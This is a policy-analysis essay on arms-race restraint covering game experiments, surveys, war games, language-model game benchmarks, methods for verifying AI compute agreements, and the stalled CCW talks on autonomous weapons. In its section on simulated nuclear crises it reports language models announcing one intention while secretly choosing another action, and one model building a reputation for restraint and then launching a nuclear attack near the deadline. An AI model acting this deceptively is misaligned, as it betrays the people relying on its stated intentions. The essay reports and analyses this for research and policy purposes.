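The formula for the trust threshold implies that people who prefer mutual restraint should be less willing to try it as exposure grows. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim tested this with Brown University students in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020). In the main version, 70 undergraduates played 15 rounds, each with a new anonymous partner. Every round contained 16 assurance games, in which students chose between options labelled "1" and "2". Mutual restraint was always worth 90 points (C) and a mutual race 60 (R), while T and S varied from game to game. At the end, the experimenters picked one game from one round and paid 35 cents a point. A student who restrained alone when S was 10 could earn $3.50 instead of the $21 from a mutual race.

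The table shows the share of students who chose restraint. T, the payoff for racing against a restrained partner, is 65 in every column except the last, where it is 25.

| S | Exposure (R − S) | Trust threshold | Round 1 | Round 15 | Round 15 with T = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 44% | 73% | 84% | 97% |
| 30 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% | 96% |
| 20 | 40 | 62% | 47% | 20% | 91% |
| 10 | 50 | 67% | 44% | 10% | 57% |

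With T at 65, lowering S from 40 to 10 cut restraint in the last round from 84% to 10%, although mutual restraint remained the best outcome for everyone. The gap grew as students gained experience. When S was 40, 73% of them restrained in the first round, well above the 44% needed for restraint to earn more than racing, and more joined them later. When S was 10, only 44% restrained at first, so on average they would have earned more by racing, and most of them switched to it. Lowering T to 25 kept restraint above 90% until exposure reached 50, so a smaller reward for racing alone can offset considerable exposure.

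The threshold alone does not determine the outcome. With T at 25 and S at 10, restraint rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another, although the students had the same payoffs and came from the same university. They had met different partners. Students also chose restraint much more often when they played one game each round instead of 16. In that version, restraint rose to a high level with T at 65 and S at 20, despite a threshold of 62%.

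Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants. Restraint again fell as exposure rose, but it varied widely between groups that faced the same threshold. In another version of their own experiment, points gave players a chance of winning $35, a method meant to make them indifferent to risk. Behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that doubts about the partner mattered more than a general dislike of gambling.

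### Judging a partner from unclear evidence

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint, but each side has to work out whether the other has cheated. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied this with 338 participants at Harvard. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In some versions the computer reversed one choice in eight at random, so a player who chose restraint sometimes defected by accident. Some players saw only what their partner had done, and others also saw what the partner had intended.

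| Payoffs | No accidents | Accidents, intentions hidden | Accidents, intentions visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, T = 3, R = 0, S = −2 | 49% | 32% | 60% |
| C = 6, T = 8, R = 0, S = −2 | 78% | 59% | 75% |

When intentions were hidden, groups with accidents chose restraint 17 to 19 percentage points less often in their last four games than groups without accidents. Showing players their partners' intentions eliminated this difference. When a partner's intention and action differed, players' next choices matched the intention 82% of the time. Similarly, a government that finds a forbidden weapon may respond less harshly if it learns that a local commander acted without orders. However, the computer reported intentions with complete certainty, which no inspector can do.

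Less accurate monitoring does not always reduce restraint. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared three kinds of information among 206 participants at New York University. Players who always saw their partner's true choice chose restraint 46% of the time. When both players saw the same reports, which were right 90% of the time, restraint rose to 58%. When each player privately received equally accurate reports about the other, restraint was again 46%. Players with unreliable reports tended to wait for more than one bad report before retaliating, which kept some false alarms from ending cooperation. But an earlier experiment with a different kind of signal, *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2008), found that players earned less as shared information became less accurate.

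In the New York game, a player who restrained alone earned only 8 points less than in a mutual race and could retaliate in the next round. With accurate monitoring, the threat of racing forever after a defection would deter cheating if the chance of another round was at least 26%, and the actual chance was 90%. By contrast, a state that ignores one alarming report about a decisive weapon may not get a chance to retaliate. Experiments of this kind are therefore more informative about routine violations than about a breakout.

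### An arms race in the laboratory

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) came closer to simulating a breakout by letting one player end the contest. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 12 rounds in which players earned money. In each round a player could buy a rocket for one Australian dollar and could pay A$1.50 to strike. The instructions used the words "tokens" for rockets and "deactivation" for strikes. If the player with more rockets struck, the other lost all previous earnings from the task and 90% of later ones. If the player with fewer rockets struck, the striker took these losses instead, and if the two had equal numbers, both did. A thirteenth round allowed only strikes.

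Because nobody could profit from striking, standard theory predicts that players who care only about money, and know this about each other, will buy no rockets and launch no strikes.

| Version | Pairs in which somebody struck | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | A$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | A$7.60 |
| Rockets visible, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | A$2.43 |
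| The same lead, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | A$3.27 |

The game produced a security dilemma even though aggression earned nothing. Players seem to have bought rockets mostly out of fear. In the first two versions, 82% of those who bought rockets said afterwards that they wanted insurance or security, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike. But when players could see each other's rockets, 13 of the 17 pairs whose arsenals became unequal ended in a strike. In nine of them, the stronger player struck as soon as they gained a lead.

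The size of the lead mattered too. In the version with a built-in lead and no trade, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half. A single purchase can reverse a lead of half a rocket, but a player who is one and a half ahead will still be ahead after the rival's next purchase and can respond then, so has less reason to strike early. This fits the idea that a longer response window makes restraint safer, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the players created the larger gaps themselves and peaceful players may have behaved differently from the start.

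Hiding the rockets probably prevented strikes because an attacker could not tell whether it would destroy the other player or itself. The result supports Coe and Vaynman's warning that information gained through inspection can make an attack more tempting. It does not show that arms agreements work better without inspection, since these players had no agreement to check.

In the version with trade, two players who agreed on a split could divide A$7 each round instead of taking their separate earnings, which were at most A$3.40 each. A strike ended the trade for good. Players nearly always agreed, usually on equal shares. Trade reduced the proportion of pairs with a strike from 70% to 27%, but players still wanted insurance and spent no less on rockets.

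### Public support when a rival has the weapon

Surveys can reach people more typical of a country than students are, but they ask about choices respondents will never have to make. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans about fully autonomous weapons. She recounts in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that a majority opposed them, including a majority of military personnel, and that people who were unsure leaned towards precaution.

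The study Carpenter was criticising, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016), took her survey as its starting point. It used two survey experiments to test whether Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depended on circumstances. Respondents were more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or non-state groups were developing them. They were also more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops. The two studies are compatible, because people can dislike a weapon and still want their country to have it if others do.

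*Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 survey with a similar result for a broader question. Support for developing AI for warfare was 30%, but it rose to 45% if adversaries were developing such weapons. The people whose answer depended on the adversary, about 15% of the public if few changed their minds in the opposite direction, reasoned like players in an assurance game. The initial 30% might support the weapons whatever a rival did, or they might have assumed that a rival was already building them. More than half of the public did not support developing the weapons even if adversaries were doing so, so fear of lone restraint increased support but did not produce a majority for an arms race.

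Questions about slowing frontier AI need the same care. People who say they support a slowdown may be picturing one that China has joined. To measure how Chinese participation affects support, a pollster would have to describe the same slowdown to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them that China had joined. Even a large difference in support would show only what voters might tolerate, which is just one influence on a government's decision.

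### Role-playing an AI race

War games give players more time and more options than surveys give respondents. Researchers first developed *Intelligence Rising* in 2018 to explore possible futures and make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Players take the roles of governments and AI companies and make decisions as the technology advances.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on structured interviews with three senior facilitators, whose experience covers 43 games over four years. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity also mattered in many games, and sudden crises could change the course of AI development.

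These recollections can help find problems that a treaty's designers might overlook, such as a rival stealing technology that everyone has promised not to develop, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often real rivals would cooperate. The players, rules and crises varied without the controls of an experiment, and the facilitators were recalling games they had helped run. A game intended to teach people about catastrophe may also make its players more worried about it than the officials they represent.

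### Language models in games of restraint

Language models can play the same game hundreds of times, and governments are exploring their use as advisers. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios to match the payoffs of standard games. In the main results, each model played both sides and was scored on how often its choices gave them the highest combined payoff.

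| Game | Scenarios | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | Claude 4.5 Opus, 98% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% |
| Assurance game | 317 | 57% | Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B, 85% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 20% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | Claude 4.5 Opus, 92% | Qwen3 8B, 36% |

On average, the models cooperated least where defection is always the better choice and most where mutual defection is the worst outcome, as the theory predicts. Individual models fit the theory less well. GPT-5.2 scored 59% in the prisoner's dilemma but only 31% in the assurance game, where restraint should be easier. Four other models also scored higher in the prisoner's dilemma than in the assurance game.

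In one prisoner's dilemma, the defence minister of a medium-sized country has prototype drones that can find and kill people without human confirmation. The minister must either accept verifiable limits or speed up deployment, and the main rival faces the same choice. If both accept limits, they keep rough military parity. If only the minister does, the rival's swarms will dominate the region, which is the minister's worst outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. The scenario clearly describes the minister's exposure if the rival does not accept limits, but a single scenario cannot show how much that exposure affected either model's answer, because the researchers did not vary the minister's loss while keeping the rest of the story fixed.

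When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models made the socially best choice less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, by 10.6 percentage points on average. When only the numbers were left in the prisoner's dilemmas, the models defected about 91% of the time. A test that describes civilians and accidents may therefore make a model look much more restrained than one that presents the same decision as a table.

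The researchers also tried five changes to the rules with six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side worked best, raising the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points across all the games. In chicken, however, mutual disaster rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models that expected the other side to give way often went straight ahead, as the theory predicts.

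### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and random accidents built into the simulation twice turned a lesser nuclear attack or threat by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

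GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended crisis games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate was zero in the open-ended games and 75% in those with a deadline. In one game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack near the end. This resembles the problem of a known last round, after which a rival can no longer retaliate. A pause in AI development with a fixed end date could create a similar temptation to defect shortly before it expires.

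But the games differed in their stakes as well as their deadlines, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios. In one of these scenarios, the leader's regime was at risk. The simulation also declared a winner each time, which may have encouraged the models to treat a crisis as something to win. Twenty-one games can reveal a surprising pattern but cannot show how often it would appear under other rules. The developers have since released newer models, which may play differently.

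### Applying the results to governments

The Brown experiment gives the best evidence that exposure itself reduces restraint, because the researchers changed S and kept the other payoffs the same. The surveys changed whether a rival had a weapon, and the arms-race experiment changed what players knew, who led and what they could gain from peace. Those changes are relevant to exposure, but they cannot isolate its effect.

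The size of the effect at Brown does not predict its size in a treaty negotiation. Lowering S by 30 points cost a student who restrained alone at most $10.50. A president who might lose a war could be far more sensitive to exposure, or could spend months finding ways to reduce it. Unlike the students, governments can talk to their counterparts, inspect their choices and call on allies, which may make restraint easier. But a student bears the whole loss from a bad decision, while a leader may pass much of it on to soldiers, other countries or a successor.

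Role players and language models are further removed from these consequences. An official who gives up a weapon in a war game is in no danger as a result, and may enjoy taking a risk they would never consider at work. A language model's choice can change when someone rewords the prompt, and its training data may have included discussions of the game it is playing. Neither can stand in for a government in which ministers, generals and intelligence agencies disagree about what the rival is doing.

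## Technical work on checking compliance

In most of the laboratory games, a computer showed each player what the other had done. Governments have to find this out for themselves, often while a rival is trying to hide it.

### What an inspector has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims. An inspector checking a limit on AI training has to be confident that:

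- the other side has no large hidden collection of AI chips
- the chips it has declared are doing no large undeclared work
- the declared work happened as described
- that work obeys the agreed rules

A cheater will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If inspectors catch 95% of violations at declared sites but find only 30% of hidden sites, a determined cheater faces about a 30% chance of detection.

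An inspector of autonomous weapons has to establish that a person decides on each attack before the weapon carries it out, and counting chips does not help with that.

For frontier AI, researchers propose several layers of checks, so that one can catch what another misses.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Intrusiveness | State of development, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips going to unknown owners | Low for states, higher for chip companies | Analysts trace most chips, but a treaty registry is only a proposal |
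| Satellite images and electricity data | Hidden data centres | Low for images, high for electricity data | Demonstrated for large sites |
| On-site counts | Missing or extra chips | High | Routine in nuclear plants, proposed for AI |
| Power sensors | Undeclared training on known chips | Moderate to high | Laboratory tests |
| Training records | False accounts of training | High, unless a secure site protects secrets | Published methods with gaps |
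| Limits built into chips | Forbidden work, which they might also block | Depends on the design | Basic features on sale, stronger ones proposed |
| Embedded evaluators | Skipped tests and unreported incidents | Very high | At least one company has promised access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Anything that people involved know | Moderate to high | Long used in other fields |

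### Finding the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and follow it to its buyer. They could later visit a random sample of buyers to check whether the chips were still there.

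Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a million untraced chips could supply several secret projects. Some governments may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres.

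Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, without anyone's permission. One automated system for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. A hundred H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its builder works hard to hide it.

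Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power at night, so a site like this with its own meter would stand out. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has already found loads of about this size by comparing the power entering parts of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%.

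Some small sites would not stand out, so inspectors would also have to visit buildings at random. Parshall counts some 235,000 places in the United States that could house such a site. If a training run of 10^26 calculations were spread over two years and about 130 small sites, fewer than 3,000 visits a year would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided they always recognised it. A run one-tenth as large would need only 13 sites, and the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 visits a year. By the same method, a run of 10^24 calculations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, could fit on two sites and would require about 90,000 visits a year. Random visits could therefore plausibly catch a frontier project, but they would be a poor way to enforce a very low ceiling.

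Parshall's estimates assume that inspectors can trust the electricity data and that the sites use the public grid. A government could use this method to police its own companies. It would be less useful against a rival government, which could falsify its records to hide a project.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can count them. Nuclear inspectors already examine new plants during construction for hidden rooms, and rely on tamper-evident cameras between visits. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centres. Inspectors could also confirm that a data centre has no power, without learning anything about its software. But the owner would lose all use of the chips, so Barnett treats this as a last resort.

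If the chips stay on, inspectors have to distinguish training new models from running existing ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Much faster measurements of individual chips seem to do better. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia chip and recorded it working with 17 AI models and on 25 other tasks. Their software used five seconds of data to distinguish training, running a model and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered.

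They also disguised training in four ways. Detection stayed at 99% or higher for three of them. For the fourth, it fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, until an additional test raised it to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached similar accuracy on nine types of chip using the chips' built-in sensors. However, the owner's software reports those readings, so inspectors would have to trust the owner or install their own sensors.

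*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested software that learned only what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause. They would also need trustworthy recordings of permitted work for comparison. The test used one chip and a very small model, so nobody can yet infer how well the method would work across a frontier data centre.

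Inspectors could check that declared training happened by repeating parts of it. The developer would keep its code, its data and copies of the model from different stages. Inspectors would pick some stages at random, rerun the training on computers they trusted and compare the results. If 2% of the stages were false, rerunning 150 would give a 95% chance of including at least one false stage. The results would match only approximately, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better ways to spot records designed to deceive.

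Inspectors checking compliance would handle the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors run their own computers inside a building guarded by the developer, so that little more than a verdict would leave the building. Sensors used to check compliance create a similar problem, because researchers have reconstructed parts of AI models from power and magnetic signals.

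Inspectors could also compare the declared work with the most the chips could have done. With a 5% error in that comparison, 5,000 chips' worth of undeclared work could go unnoticed in a cluster of 100,000. To reduce the error, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far designed only in outline, that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking. Devices between individual chips would record more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to fit them.

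### Limits built into chips

Some AI chips already have security features that could help inspectors. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used it to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

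The partners in that pilot were cooperating, but a state that wanted to cheat would attack the chips, and Baker and colleagues doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Many hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

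Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed alternative, would put a separate security processor alongside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that rivals could design the processor together, or that each could supply one of two processors, with the device locking if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would test a random sample of devices from the factory. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, testing one in every thousand produced would give inspectors a 63% chance of picking at least one of the altered devices. Testing three in every thousand would raise that chance to 95%.

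### Why easy exit may make an agreement more stable

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that an agreement may be more stable if chips only report forbidden work than if they block it, even though blocking seems safer. Under a reporting agreement, each side can leave quickly. A state that detected a violation could start racing at once, without first having to unlock its own chips. A state that expects such a fast response has less to gain by cheating.

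In the study's model, mutual compliance is worth 1 to each side (C), and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *v* be the value of winning, *d* the chance of catastrophe in a race and *h* the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The expected payoff from defecting first is then

T = *v*(1 − *d*)*h*

and each side does better to comply if this is below 1. With *v* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, compliance is better as long as *h* is below 74%. Suppose a quick reply keeps *h* to 55%, while a rival stuck with locked chips would let it rise to 80%. T is then 0.74 in the first case and 1.08 in the second, so only the agreement that is easy to leave deters defection. If *v* were 2, however, T would be 0.99 even with the quick reply, leaving almost no margin.

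Easy exit is also dangerous because both sides would keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so the agreement could collapse into a sudden race after one violation or false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps, starting with a request for an explanation, then closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. Hardware enforcement would be better if a few hours of cheating could settle the contest, because the other side could not respond in time. Baker and colleagues consider such a quick win implausible at present.

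The argument also depends on early detection. Even if the agreement were easy to leave, a secret project on undeclared chips could run for months without the other parties responding. Easy exit therefore makes good monitoring more useful but cannot replace it.

### Evaluators, whistleblowers and spies

Checks on hardware cannot show whether a company ignored a warning from its own safety team. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving outside "embedded evaluators" continuing access like that of employees (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians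 Are* describes a similar role for inspectors in laboratories and data centres, who could question staff and examine the machines.

Evaluators could notice problems that no sensor would detect, but they might also learn how to build the model. A company may accept that risk with an organisation it trusts. The American government would be much less likely to accept Chinese inspectors in leading American laboratories, and China would probably be just as reluctant to admit Americans. Evaluators also need independence. A company that admits them voluntarily can withdraw their access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Amodei's commitment shows that one company is willing to try the method, but it does not yet show how much evaluators would detect.

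Whistleblowers can reveal violations without new technology. The papers describing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, three models from 2023 and 2024, listed 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would do so. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. Real employees influence one another, and a government can choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower. Baker and colleagues recommend private meetings between inspectors and staff, anonymous reporting and financial rewards.

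Interviews might reveal conflicting accounts, and intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's consent. Insiders did the most to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, though only after many years. As AI does more of the work of building AI, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

### What weakens checks on compute

Nearly all these checks assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Satellites start to miss data centres at around 10,000 chips, and a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 after about two years at the slower rate or seven months at the faster one.

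Developers can also spread training across many smaller sites, and older or consumer chips may add unregistered computing power. Governments could respond by lowering the legal limits or restricting the memory of unregistered machines. But inspectors would then have to monitor many more people, most of whom would be doing nothing dangerous.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips may run on only a few. Monitoring large data centres is therefore not enough to contain a dangerous model once it exists. Inspectors also could not be sure that a developer had deleted every copy, since even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. For these reasons, Barnett favours preventing anyone from training such a model.

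Research that makes training more efficient may need little computing. Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to check their treaty's limits on such research. Barnett thinks the small number of leading researchers helps, because others might notice if several of them disappeared to join a secret project. That advantage would shrink if AI systems could do the research. Amodei writes that AI's growing ability to build its successors has been the main reason for faster progress since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, inspectors may soon have to monitor how developers use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

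Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot stop a given capability from eventually spreading. They would use it to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what others will later be able to build. Limits on chip production could give governments more time. This aim is more realistic than a permanent ban, but it is useful only if defences are possible.

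### Why autonomy in weapons is hard to inspect

The software that selects a drone's targets may run on a small chip inside the drone, so checks on large data centres would miss it. The difference between supervised and unsupervised attack can also be a single condition in that software. For example, a drone might find a vehicle, send a picture to its operator and fire only if the operator approves. Removing the approval requirement would let the drone attack on its own, with no change to its body, camera, warhead or radio. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could recognise a banned missile as it left the factory, but inspectors could not recognise an unsupervised drone that way.

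Inspectors could read a drone's program, but the next update might make their findings out of date. Armies have good reasons to update drones often, for example when an enemy changes its jamming or camouflage, so an update would not be suspicious in itself. Reading the program could also expose the drone's weaknesses.

Even a perfect reading of a drone's software would not show how its operator behaves. Inspectors could confirm that the drone waits for somebody to press a button, but the operator might press it for every picture without looking.

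### Substitutes for inspecting the software

An army could keep a secure log of every attack, recording who approved it, when, and what information they had. After a disputed strike, investigators could compare the log with radio records and the operator's account. Logs would help commanders and courts hold their own forces to the rules. They would reassure an enemy much less, because the army would control its own logs and be unlikely to share them during a war.

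Secure hardware might one day prove which program a weapon was running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a drone whose owner could prove that its AI would refuse to take part in offensive action, but calls this one of its most speculative ideas. Proving that a drone waits for approval might be simpler, because the software would not have to judge which actions are offensive. An army would still have to fit its weapons with a device that its enemy trusted, and the enemy would need to know that nobody had removed it.

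Limits on visible features are easier to check. The same study suggests that states could agree not to build huge new fleets of drones, and that others could verify compliance fairly well without special chips. A treaty could also limit range or warhead size, or ban armed drones without a radio receiver, since these cannot receive approval after launch. But having a receiver would not prove that anyone used it. Limits on numbers and range would also apply to supervised drones, so armies would have to give up more than autonomy. Armies might also be able to convert civilian drones for military use quickly.

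Rules on use could restrict where autonomous weapons attack, or forbid them to target people. Outsiders can often establish where a strike happened and what it hit, so they could check these rules more easily than a requirement for human approval. The pace of an attack may also provide evidence about human approval. If 20 operators were responsible for 1,000 strikes in ten minutes, each would have had an average of 12 seconds per decision. But investigators could not learn the number of operators from the wreckage.

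A state might accept these weaker checks if an undetected violation would give its rival only a small advantage. It would have more reason to refuse if the rival could switch thousands of drones to unsupervised attack at the start of a war, because it might not discover the violation until the drones attacked.

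## Autonomous weapons: talks and practice

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but still have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. One reason is that no army wants its weapons to wait for human approval while the enemy's do not. But some governments object for reasons that would hold even if every rival signed. The main opponents also worked hard to prevent negotiations on a treaty, even though they could have declined to join it.

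### Talks in which every state has a veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members can add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and each state chooses which to accept. The newest protocol dates from 2003. Members decide by consensus, so any one member can block a new protocol. Amnesty International UK blamed Russia and the United States for the failure of the previous review conference, in 2021.

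A group of government experts then spent three years discussing what a new agreement might contain. In August 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026), its chair reminded delegates that their task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the draft was already a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later United Nations transcript. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, considered the final version heavily watered down.

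No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons four years in a row.

| Vote in the First Committee | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The ICRC reported the 164 votes in 2023. The next two counts are from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The latest is from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States cast the five votes against the 2026 resolution, which called for negotiations on "an instrument".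 The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution.

These large majorities are weak evidence of how much exposure governments would accept, because a state that votes for a resolution gives up no weapons and can later reject whatever the negotiators produce.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the November 2026 review conference to start negotiations and finish a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

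*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, Monday 16 November. By Thursday evening delegates had put the main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the pro-treaty states made a series of concessions, accepting first a "framework protocol", which nobody could fully explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

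At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., the conference had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write a text. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed it but told reporters that the glass could be half full or half empty, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The pessimistic reading seems more accurate, because Russia and the United States each kept a veto over any binding rule without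 giving anything up.

### Would the objections survive if everyone signed?

A government that fears being left exposed might agree to restraint if inspection were better, or if its promise took effect only when its rivals joined. For a government that thinks the world is better off with autonomous weapons, C is below R, and reassurance about its rivals will not help.

The American case is mostly of this second kind. In a working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States argued that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, that nobody has shown them to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians". It proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument, which states could update as the technology changed.

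One argument in the American paper comes closer to exposure. The paper warned that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because its rules would apply only to the countries that ratified it, so American forces could be bound while an enemy was not. But fear of that outcome (S) does not seem to be the only motive. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes the vow in President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons systems. A government that wants to dominate is also attracted by T, the gain from arming while others hold back.

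Russia also says that existing law is enough, and has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. This argument could reflect fear of Western technology or a wish to keep using its own weapons in Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the goal of that year's resolution unacceptable. A government worried mainly about its vulnerability might be expected to offer to accept binding limits if the United States did, but Russia has not made that offer.

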